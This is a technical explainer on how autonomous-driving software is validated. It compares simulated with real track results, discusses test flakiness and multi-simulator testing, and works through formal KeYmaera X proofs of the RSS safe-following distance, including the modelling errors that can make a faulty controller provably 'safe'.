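An early attempt to measure the gap between simulated and real results with a full-size car used a test site in Concord, California. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 driving software at the site, and built a detailed copy of the site in the LGSVL simulator.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and walks on. The runs varied in when the pedestrian set off (after 7 to 15 s), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 s). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper, came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian.

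Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven tests for the track and left out one group of unsafe cases that the equipment could not easily reproduce. A motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road, and someone started the platform by hand at the end of a countdown. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
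|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. In one unsafe run, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. In the only unsafe run of a case that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation.

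Neither percentage is a general error rate. The eight runs repeat only two cases, so they are not independent. Even if they were, five unsafe results would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%, at 95% confidence.

The simulator could miss most real failures despite the 93.3%. If both percentages applied to all 1,294 tests, about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated-unsafe cases and about 85 of the 1,268 simulated-safe ones would be real failures, so the simulator would have missed more than four fifths of them. This estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because two thirds of the "safe" track runs came from cases that the team had picked for being close to failure. To estimate an error rate, the team would have had to pick the track tests at random. Even then, the rate would apply only to this intersection, this car and a version of Apollo from January 2019.

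### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

Fremont and colleagues listed likely causes of the mismatch, including GPS errors, imprecise physics and different computer hardware, but could not measure each one separately. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made more progress on this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* by using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles.

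They compared real runs with three kinds of test. In pure simulation, everything is virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives, but its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

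| Software and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, first room, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, first room, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

On an easier course in the first room, neither system failed a run in any kind of test. The end-to-end network failed on the hard course only in simulation, but in the second room it passed the simulated tests and failed with the real car. The network had learned from real images of the first room. The team thinks it passed the simulated tests because the simulator's visuals stayed the same and didn't show how different the second room looked.

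To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception.

Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns but only 14% too small in right turns, and the researchers suspect that someone had calibrated the simulator on right turns. Still, errors in sensing changed the results more than errors in motion. This may not be true of a full-size car, whose tyres and brakes are under much greater forces than those of a model car moving at walking pace.

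Some newer simulators learn to produce sensor data from real recordings. They may turn rendered images into realistic ones, or reconstruct a street from recorded drives and show it from new viewpoints. This should help with sensor errors in particular. But according to the small-car study, researchers had mostly tested image translation on single components, which can miss failures of the whole car. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that learned images are still synthetic, and that making them more realistic does not establish that simulated and physical tests give the same result. Better image scores do not show how often a car that passes in a learned simulator would also pass on the road.

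### When the same test gives different verdicts

Repeating the same simulated test can also give different results. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported that CARLA produced significantly different runs from identical starting conditions. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of its tests were flaky, meaning that they sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The percentage depended on the definition of failure. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image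 rendering and tasks that run in parallel among the causes of flakiness.

Small variations matter most near the limit of what the car can handle. Suppose the two cars start 50 m apart and the lead car brakes at 4.5 m/s². The follower stops 2.3 m behind the lead car, but the two collide if the follower's software happens to react a tenth of a second later. A tester who runs such a test only once may miss the failure. If a test fails in one run out of ten, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

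Differences between simulated and real results don't always come from the simulator. LGSVL is deterministic, yet the car took a slightly different path each time Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation. The variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, and Apollo may vary in a real car too. On the track, minimum distances ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m across five runs of one case, though imprecise starts probably explain some of this spread.

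Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran a lane-keeping system on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Their tool, MultiSim, runs each candidate test in two simulators and directs the search towards tests that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were reproduced across simulators, compared with 47% when the search used only one. A failure that occurs in several simulators is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them, but the simulators may share a mistake, such as modelling every road as dry.

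### Combining fast and detailed simulators

Detailed simulators are slow, so it makes sense to run most tests in a simpler one if the two usually agree. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how often they agree. They tested Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, in CARLA and in a basic simulator that gives the software the exact positions of obstacles. They also tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, in BeamNG.tech, which has detailed physics, and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad. The two-car example uses exact positions and constant braking rates, so it is about as simple as the basic simulators.

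The team ran 592 scenarios in both the simple and the detailed simulator. The results agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly because the driving software passed the easy scenarios in both simulators. Only 1.7% of scenarios led to a failure in both. According to the paper's precision and recall figures, fewer than one in ten failures in the simple simulators recurred in the detailed ones, and only 11% to 25% of failures in the detailed simulators also occurred in the simple ones. These figures imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures, although the paper's text says the opposite.

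SimFusion trains a classifier on the paired results to estimate how likely the two simulators are to agree on a new scenario. If the estimate is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. The results guide the search towards more dangerous scenarios.

The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate method. The surrogate method uses a statistical model to predict how dangerous a scenario is, and skips the simulation when the prediction is clear enough. Each method had 3 hours to search for failures in emergency braking, 2.5 hours for a car cutting in and 6 hours for a motorway lane change. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed.

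| Scenario | Simple only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The simple simulators were faster, taking about 16 s per emergency-braking test instead of 30 s, and 80 s per lane-change test instead of 320 s. But on their own they found almost nothing. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulators alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, longer than two of the searches, so the method saves time only if testers reuse the classifier. With this time spread over six searches, SimFusion needed 62 s per confirmed failure, while the surrogate method needed 99 s.

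SimFusion's passes are much less reliable than its failures. The team reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one, and 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed. A tester should therefore not treat these passes as evidence of safety. Since the study compares simulators only with each other, even a confirmed failure might not occur in a real car.

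### Validating a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers record real runs, repeat them in simulation under the conditions that actually occurred, and compare the two. After the track tests, Fremont and colleagues ran five new simulations for each of several track runs, using the dummy's recorded movements. Otherwise, a dummy that started late would have looked like an error in the simulator.

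They then compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in space or time. The distance is 1 if two runs are identical except for one point that is 1 m off, or if they are identical except that one is 1 s late. The average distance between real and simulated runs was between 5 and 11, depending on the test, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope.

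Another measure, the average mismatch over the whole path, gave only 0.9 to 1.4 for the same runs. The worst case is more informative for safety, because a car can follow its predicted path closely for most of a run but be far from it when the pedestrian is in front.

A reliable limit on the error would let engineers apply some simulated results to the real car. Suppose they know that the simulated gap between the two cars is never wrong by more than 3 m. In the test with a 70 m starting gap, the simulated follower stops 5.0 m short, so the real one must stop at least 2.0 m short. In the 50 m test, the simulated follower stops only 2.3 m short, so the real one might still crash. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees of this kind. A reliable limit is also hard to establish in practice, because a few recorded runs give only the largest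 error seen so far.

Engineers also need to compare pass/fail verdicts from simulation and the real car, including on tests that the simulated car passed, because only those tests can reveal false confidence. It helps to compare where failures happen, too. In the small-car study, the modular system failed in two vehicle-in-the-loop runs and four real ones, but the failures happened in different places, so the two kinds of test agreed less than the counts suggest.

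These comparisons support the simulator's accuracy only in the conditions they cover, so engineers should state those conditions. Anyone who had checked the model car's simulator only in right turns would have missed its much larger error in left turns. A braking model that matches measurements on dry roads may be badly wrong on wet ones.

### What the rules require

The United Nations rules on automated driving also restrict what manufacturers can use a simulator for. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, provides common requirements for a wider group of countries, including the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a vehicle-regulation website's summary of the draft global regulation, manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,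 that the system can drive safely.

Regulation 185 will not take effect within about a month, as UN News expected of the new rules in June 2026. The UN Secretary-General received the draft only on 28 July, so the six-month period in the United Nations notice cannot end before late January 2027.

To prove that their virtual tools are credible, manufacturers may have to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and programs that work with it) and identify its limitations. An amendment to the global regulation, proposed on 10 June during the drafting process and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require this.

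The European Union's 2022 approval rules set criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on assessing them.

Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of this part of Regulation 185. Under the proposal, assessors could run these tests virtually but would be expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If a manufacturer had validated its braking model only on dry roads, a simulated stop in the rain would fall outside that scope.

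## How a theorem prover shows that a driving rule prevents collisions

To prove a claim about every run, a theorem prover needs a model that includes all of them. A car's model has to combine the software's decisions, which happen at separate moments, with the car's motion, which continues between them. Engineers call a system that combines the two a hybrid system, and a hybrid program is a formal model of one, written much like a computer program.

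### Writing two cars as a program

In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), the computer scientist André Platzer surveys differential dynamic logic, a language he developed for writing hybrid programs and proving claims about them. The programs consist of a few kinds of statement.

| Statement | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `t := 0` | Set the clock to zero |
| Free choice | `a₁ := *` | Give the follower any acceleration at all |
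| Test | `?(a₁ ≤ 2)` | Continue only if the acceleration is at most 2 m/s² |
| Differential equation | `{x₁' = v₁ & v₁ ≥ 0}` | Let the position change at speed v₁ for any length of time, as long as v₁ is not negative |
| Sequence | `α; β` | Run α, then β |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| Repetition | `α*` | Run α any number of times, including none |

A free choice followed by a test allows a range of values. For example, `a₁ := *; ?(−8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2)` lets the follower do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². A run that fails a test drops out of the model rather than counting as a crash, so claims about the program don't cover it.

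Strauss and Mitsch express the RSS following rule as a program that repeats one control cycle:

```
( ( ?(x₂ − x₁ ≥ safeDist); free driving
    ∪
    ?(x₂ − x₁ ≤ safeDist); proper response );
  t := 0;
  { x₁' = v₁, x₂' = v₂, v₁' = a₁, v₂' = a₂, t' = 1
    & v₁ ≥ 0 ∧ v₂ ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ρ } )*
```

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the follower and the lead car, and a₁ and a₂ are their accelerations. The clock t limits each cycle to the reaction time ρ, so the follower makes a new decision at least once every ρ.

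The part before the clock is a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. In free driving, both cars may choose any acceleration between −a_maxBrake and a_maxAccel. In the proper response, the follower must brake at a_minBrake or harder, while the lead car may do anything except brake harder than a_maxBrake. A stopped car may remain stopped. At exactly the safe distance, the follower may use either free driving or the proper response. One proof covers any controller that stays within this envelope, whether cautious or aggressive.

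The article prints the limit on the lead car's acceleration without its minus sign, as a₂ ≥ a_maxBrake. As printed, the limit would force a moving lead car to accelerate at 8 m/s² or more whenever the follower came too close. It has to be a₂ ≥ −a_maxBrake, which matches the article's explanation. KeYmaera X works from a separate input file, so a misprint in the article does not by itself invalidate the proof.

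The safety theorem has the form

init → [program] x₁ ≤ x₂.

It means that if the starting conditions hold, the follower is not past the lead car after any run of the program. The starting conditions are that the gap is at least the safe distance, neither car is moving backwards, ρ and a_maxAccel are positive, and a_minBrake is positive but smaller than a_maxBrake.

### The safe distance, term by term

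The RSS rule comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its safe-distance formula follows the same steps as the earlier calculation of the 65.04 m gap, except that the lead car brakes at its limit of 8 m/s², the worst case, instead of at 6 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Follower at its starting speed, during the reaction time | v₁ρ | 25 m |
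| Extra distance because it accelerates | ½ a_maxAccel ρ² | + 1 m |
| Follower braking to a stop | (v₁ + ρ a_maxAccel)² / (2 a_minBrake) | + 91.125 m |
| Lead car braking to a stop | v₂² / (2 a_maxBrake) | − 39.0625 m |
| Safe distance | | 78.0625 m |

The safe distance in the running example is therefore about 78.1 m. The sum can be negative if the lead car is much faster than the follower. For example, it is −10.1 m when the follower is driving at 10 m/s and the lead car at 25 m/s. When the sum is negative, the rule sets the safe distance to zero.

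Comparing the two stopping points is still enough if the follower starts out slower than the lead car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that in this worst case, once the two cars reach the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Strauss and Mitsch's article leaves out the ρ² in the second row of the table, but *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) includes it. The omission makes no difference when the reaction time ρ is 1 s, but when ρ is 2 s, the misprinted formula gives a distance 3 m too short.

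### A condition that every cycle preserves

The program can repeat its control cycle any number of times, so nobody can check the cycles one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves.

The condition "the cars have not collided yet" is true at the start, but a cycle may not preserve it. A follower driving at 25 m/s one metre behind a stationary car satisfies this condition but is about to crash. In one example from Platzer's survey, a follower accelerates for too long, and by the time it brakes, it can no longer avoid the crash. The invariant must exclude such states, so it has to include speeds as well as positions.

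The solution is to compare where the cars would stop. The follower's stopping point is where it would come to rest if it braked at a_minBrake from now on, and the lead car's is where it would come to rest under its hardest braking:

s₁ = x₁ + v₁² / (2 a_minBrake)

s₂ = x₂ + v₂² / (2 a_maxBrake).

The invariant J is that x₁ ≤ x₂ and s₁ ≤ s₂, which means that the follower is behind the lead car and would also stop behind it.

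The article's formula for J has the follower's speed v₁ in both fractions, but the second must contain v₂. With v₁ in both, a follower at 25 m/s would satisfy J only 39.1 m behind a stationary car, although the follower needs 78.1 m to stop.

The loop rule of differential dynamic logic reduces the safety theorem to three smaller claims:

init → J

J → x₁ ≤ x₂

J → [one cycle] J.

The starting conditions imply J because the safe distance leaves room to accelerate for a whole reaction time before braking, while J only requires enough room to brake immediately. With both cars at 25 m/s, J requires a gap of 39.1 m, and the starting conditions guarantee 78.1 m. J implies x₁ ≤ x₂ because that inequality is one of its two parts.

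Most of the work is in showing that a cycle preserves J. The easiest way to see it is to work out how fast the stopping points move:

s₁' = v₁ (1 + a₁ / a_minBrake)

s₂' = v₂ (1 + a₂ / a_maxBrake).

The lead car never brakes harder than a_maxBrake, so its stopping point s₂ never moves backward (s₂' ≥ 0). In the proper response, the follower brakes at a_minBrake or harder, so its stopping point s₁ never moves forward (s₁' ≤ 0). If s₁ ≤ s₂ at the start of such a cycle, it therefore remains true throughout.

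In free driving, the follower's stopping point moves furthest forward if the follower accelerates at a_maxAccel for the full reaction time. The safe distance allows for exactly this case, and the program permits free driving only when the gap is at least this distance. So s₁ ≤ s₂ still holds at every moment of the cycle.

The follower also has to stay behind the lead car during the cycle. If it got past, at some moment it would be both ahead and faster. Since a_minBrake is smaller than a_maxBrake, it would also need more room to stop, so its stopping point would lie beyond the lead car's, which contradicts s₁ ≤ s₂.

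These three claims cover trips of any length. J holds at the start, and any cycle that begins with J true also ends with J true, so J holds after every cycle. Each cycle lasts at most one second, so an hour's drive takes at least 3,600 cycles, but its proof is no longer than the proof for a ten-second drive.

The table shows the worst case in the running example, with the vehicles starting exactly the safe distance apart. It gives both stopping points as distances from the follower's starting position.

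| Time | Follower's speed | Lead car's speed | Gap | Follower's stopping point | Lead car's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 78.1 m | 78.1 m | 117.1 m |
| 1 s | 27 m/s | 17 m/s | 73.1 m | 117.1 m | 117.1 m |
| 2 s | 23 m/s | 9 m/s | 61.1 m | 117.1 m | 117.1 m |
| 7.75 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 117.1 m | 117.1 m |

The follower uses up its 39 m margin in the first second. By then, the safe distance at the new speeds is 115.1 m but the gap is only 73.1 m, so the follower has to brake, and from then on neither vehicle's stopping point moves.

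### What KeYmaera X checks

An argument like this one can contain mistakes that a human reader misses. KeYmaera X accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic. Many of these rules break a program into parts. For example, to prove a claim about `α ∪ β`, it is enough to prove it for α and β separately. This is how the proof splits into free driving and proper response. Platzer explains that people only have to check a small number of simple rules once, and anything the prover derives from them is then correct, however long the derivation.

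After enough of these steps, only inequalities between real numbers remain. KeYmaera X passes them to outside programs, such as Z3 and Wolfram Mathematica, and accepts their answers without checking them. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) mention in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that a replacement with its own correctness proof is under development.

Strauss and Mitsch had KeYmaera X solve the differential equations instead of using the rates at which the stopping points move. The solution gives positions such as x₁ + v₁t + ½a₁t², and they then had to prove that J holds for these new positions and speeds. Algorithms can, in principle, determine whether any such inequality holds, but this one involves eleven symbols, and in the free-driving case it was too complicated for the algorithms to finish in a reasonable time.

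The researchers therefore broke it into smaller claims. One was that the safe distance is still large enough if the cycle ends early, at any time t before ρ. Others compared the follower's actual braking distance with its worst-case distance, and the lead car's actual stopping point with its earliest possible one. The researchers did not need to break up the proper-response case.

They also proved a rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and have the follower's limits from the running example, they need 117.1 m each, or 234.3 m in total. They leave sideways motion to future work. A car has to stop before it reverses, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proofs for motion along the lane don't carry over directly.

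### Why a shorter distance is not enough

A rule that required a gap of a kilometre would also prevent collisions, but it would be useless in traffic. Strauss and Mitsch's second theorem is that the RSS distance is the shortest that prevents collisions. If the gap is shorter than this by any amount ε, at least one possible run ends with the follower past the lead car.

The worst case is such a run. If the two cars in the running example start 77 m apart, the lead car stops 116.1 m from the follower's starting position. The follower needs 117.1 m to stop, so it would end up about 1.1 m past that point.

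The distance is minimal only for a follower that might use the whole envelope. If its software never accelerates during the reaction time and merely holds its speed, it needs

25 + 78.125 − 39.0625 = 64.1 m.

The model printed for this theorem needs a correction. It keeps the earlier starting condition that the gap is at least the safe distance, and adds a condition that the gap is smaller than that distance. No situation meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true only because it applies to no situation.

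Even with the extra condition removed, the theorem doesn't hold in the printed model at some low speeds. A cycle in the model ends as soon as either car stops, so the follower can brake early. If both cars drive at 4 m/s, the formula gives 8.5 m, but 7.5 m is enough in the model. A real follower that takes the full second to react would need the 8.5 m. The problem does not arise if the lead car needs at least the reaction time to stop, as in the running example, or if it is stationary from the start.

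### Proofs for in-lane driving

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies the same logic to software that drives a car within its lane. The software has two parts. A nominal controller, which can be any algorithm, including a neural network, requests an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller passes on the request if the acceleration is safe, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. The proof therefore only has to cover the safety controller.

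In its simplest version, the requirement is that the car must not be moving when it reaches a critical position, such as a stop line or the back of a stationary car. The team proved five designs safe, which differ in how the safety controller decides whether to intervene.

The most cautious design assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as it can until the next decision. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s, decides once a second, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s². The safety controller then steps in when the critical position is less than

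20 + 1 + 22² / (2 × 8) = 51.3 m

away. A more permissive design uses the acceleration that the nominal controller has actually requested. If the request is to hold the current speed, it waits until the distance falls below 45 m. The team used KeYmaera X to prove that the permissive design never steps in earlier than the cautious one, whatever the speeds and limits.

The permissive design also revealed a dangerous special case. Its original formula for the distance the car needs was

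vT + ½a_nT² + (v + a_nT)² / (2b),

where T is the time between decisions, a_n the requested acceleration and b the hardest braking. This fails if the car stops before T is over. Suppose it is moving at 2 m/s and the nominal controller asks it to brake at 4 m/s². It stops after half a second, having travelled 0.5 m. But the formula treats the car as if it then reversed for the other half second, and gives

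2 − 2 + (−2)² / 16 = 0.25 m.

If the critical position is 0.3 m away, the safety controller approves the request and the car overshoots that position by 0.2 m. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula by adding a separate case for a car that stops early.

They also found that a small change to the model would have hidden the fault. The incorrect formula became provable if each cycle ended with a test that exactly T seconds had passed. A car that stops early cannot complete the cycle, because the model does not allow negative speed, so the test discards the run that contains the overshoot.

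The proofs also made the requirements more precise. The team started from a general one, that the software shall "at all times output a safe acceleration request". To complete a proof, they had to state what the safety controller needs from the rest of the car, and each of these assumptions became a requirement for another component:

- The nominal controller has to keep its requests within fixed limits.
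- The component that sets the critical position has to place it at least one emergency braking distance ahead.
- The vehicle's motion control has to carry out the acceleration it receives.

The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, so the guarantee doesn't apply on a steep, slippery hill. The manufacturer could exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

### What a proof costs

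Platzer notes that even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim, and none can refute every false one. This limits full automation, but people can still prove particular systems safe, as the car examples show.

In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) call a property robust if it remains true after any sufficiently small disturbance. They showed that every true claim in a large class of robust claims, such as that an aircraft can reach a given range of altitudes, has a proof. If the claim is also bounded in time and space, and a small disturbance would not change the answer, a computer can always decide whether it is true.

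The car-following theorem falls outside this class for two reasons. It covers trips of unlimited length, but the result applies to claims about every run only if the length is bounded. It also allows the cars to touch, and when they do, the smallest disturbance would push one past the other.

In practice, much of the effort goes into finding invariants, which Selvaraj and colleagues did by hand. Once a person has supplied good invariants, a computer can often complete the proof. Mitsch and colleagues describe a water-tank controller for which another theorem prover, HHLPy, generated more than 690 claims from human-written invariants and proved them all automatically.

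Their report covers the theorem-proving part of the same annual competition that compares falsification tools. KeYmaera X tried each problem with a complete proof script, with hints such as loop invariants, and with no help. The table shows how many problems it proved in 2026.

| Type of problem | Problems | Full script | Hints | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small designs of many kinds | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
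| Complicated continuous motion | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Larger case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the result without help rose from 59 in 2025. Hints did worse than no help because KeYmaera X no longer switches to full automation when a user's hint fails.

In each of the two years, five of the case studies, which come from train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robotics, were proved without help. KeYmaera X checked the scripted proofs in an average of 9.2 seconds, not counting the time people spent writing the scripts.

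Language models can now write some of these scripts. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-5 proposes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. GPT-5's mistakes waste time and money, but they can't lead to a proof of a false claim as long as KeYmaera X and the arithmetic programs it relies on are correct.

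The team chose five difficult case studies: animal populations, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the cooling of a nuclear plant, and an electrical-style oscillator. None of them involves one car following another. KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none of the five. With GPT-5, the system proved all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 in model fees per case. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of earlier attempts, it proved only two.

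The actual fees were about $6 to $16 per case. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days to prove. The system proved it for about $13 in two rounds of parallel runs, which took 47 and 40 minutes.

GPT-5 also found invariants. In the population problem, a forest department can add predators and prey but never remove any, and must keep both populations above a minimum. GPT-5's 49-line script uses the invariant that neither population exceeds its equilibrium level. The department can then always add enough animals to reach equilibrium, where both populations stay constant until it can act again.

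Kabra and colleagues also had the system design control envelopes, which is harder than proving a given one safe. In the two-car example, this would mean finding the safe-distance rule. With a spending limit of $10 per case, the system succeeded in four of the five cases but reached the limit on the cooling problem.

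## What a safety proof leaves out

A safety theorem of the form init → [program] x₁ ≤ x₂ means that if the cars start as init requires and then do only what the program allows, the follower never passes the lead car. If a real car does something outside the program, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that car. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) ties the validity of a proof directly to the validity of its model.

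Some of the conditions are easy to find because they are in init. Others, such as the limit on how hard the lead car brakes, are in the tests. Still others are in the differential equations, which have no term for a slope or a slippery road.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose both cars in the running example drive at 25 m/s and the follower keeps exactly the 78.1 m that the RSS formula requires. Each row of the table gives the gap the follower would need if only one assumption changed.

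| What the proof assumes | What is true instead | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| The follower can brake at 4 m/s² | It can brake at only 3 m/s² | 108.4 m |
| The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | It brakes at 9 m/s² | 82.4 m |
| The follower reacts within 1 s | It takes 1.3 s | 90.3 m |
| The follower knows the lead car's speed | The lead car is driving at 23 m/s, not 25 m/s | 84.1 m |
| The follower knows the gap | Its sensor reads 3 m too much | 81.1 m on the sensor |

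Weak brakes have the largest effect here. The follower covers 26 m before it brakes and then needs 27²/(2 × 3) = 121.5 m to stop, while the lead car stops after 39.1 m. With a gap of 78.1 m, the follower hits the stationary lead car at 13.5 m/s (49 km/h).

Reduced braking is more dangerous when it affects only the follower, through worn brakes or a patch of ice, than when a slippery road affects both cars. If neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s², a gap of 43.3 m is enough, because the lead car also takes longer to stop.

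The proof also assumes that both cars stay in one lane. Strauss and Mitsch measure positions along the lane, so a bend counts as straight road, and the model contains the same two cars throughout. If a third car pulls in 30 m ahead at 25 m/s, the follower has a new lead car and the starting condition is false. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car should also swerve into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, provided this doesn't cause another collision. The proof doesn't cover that manoeuvre because the model has no sideways motion.

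Engineers can add detail to a model, but this makes the proof harder. Strauss and Mitsch note that adding tyre friction would give equations of motion whose solutions can't be written as formulas, so the proof would need more advanced methods.

### Formulas that are true without content

Runs that fail a test drop out of the model, so if every run of α fails one, [α]P is true whatever P is. Suppose a modeller makes a mistake and writes

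`a₁ := *; ?(a₁ ≥ 2 ∧ a₁ ≤ −4)`.

No acceleration is both at least 2 and at most −4, so no control cycle can finish. In the only remaining runs, the cars stay at their starting positions, so KeYmaera X would correctly prove that they never collide. Contradictory starting conditions, like those printed with the minimal-distance theorem, have the same effect.

A modelling error can also limit how much time passes in the model. If the two-car program doesn't reset the clock t at the start of each cycle, all the cycles together can last no longer than the reaction time of one second. Two cars that both start at 25 m/s can get at most 5 m closer in that time, so a follower that never brakes would be provably safe with a starting gap of 5 m.

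Stopped cars can cause the same problem. The model doesn't allow negative speeds, so a stopped car that has to brake at 4 m/s² cannot follow its equation of motion for any length of time, and nothing else in the model can move either. Strauss and Mitsch therefore let a stopped car choose zero acceleration.

To catch a contradictory test, engineers can prove a second formula with ⟨ ⟩ instead of [ ]. This formula states that at least one run completes a cycle safely. Proving it would not reveal the missing clock reset, because the first cycle works normally.

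### Two ways to prove a faulty controller safe

*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) analyses two subtler errors. In both, the model has many runs but omits those that would expose the controller's fault. In the paper's example, a car starts at rest and must not pass an obstacle at position x_c, so its position x must satisfy x ≤ x_c. As in the in-lane proofs, a nominal controller requests an acceleration and a safety controller can override it.

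```
( x_c := *; ?(x_c − x ≥ v²/6);
  a := *; ?(−3 ≤ a ≤ 2);
  if x_c − x < v + 1 then a := −4;
  t := 0; { x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 1 } )*
```

The four lines represent the obstacle, the nominal controller, the safety controller and the car's motion. The numbers come from the researchers' example, except for the emergency braking rate, which the researchers require only to exceed 3 m/s². The safety controller brakes if a second of full acceleration would take the car past the obstacle. It is faulty because it doesn't check whether the car could still stop after that second.

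The test on the obstacle's position excludes obstacles that appear too close for the car to stop by braking at 3 m/s². This rules out cases that no controller could be expected to handle, such as an obstacle appearing right in front of a moving car, but it also rules out situations in which the controller itself has made it impossible to stop in time.

Suppose the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle and the nominal controller requests 1.8 m/s². The safety controller accepts, because even 2 m/s² would take the car exactly 1 m. After one second the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has 0.1 m left, so on a real road it would crash. The model begins the next cycle by choosing a new obstacle position, and the test discards every position less than 0.54 m ahead, so the obstacle has to move away from the car. KeYmaera X proves this model safe with the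 loop invariant x ≤ x_c.

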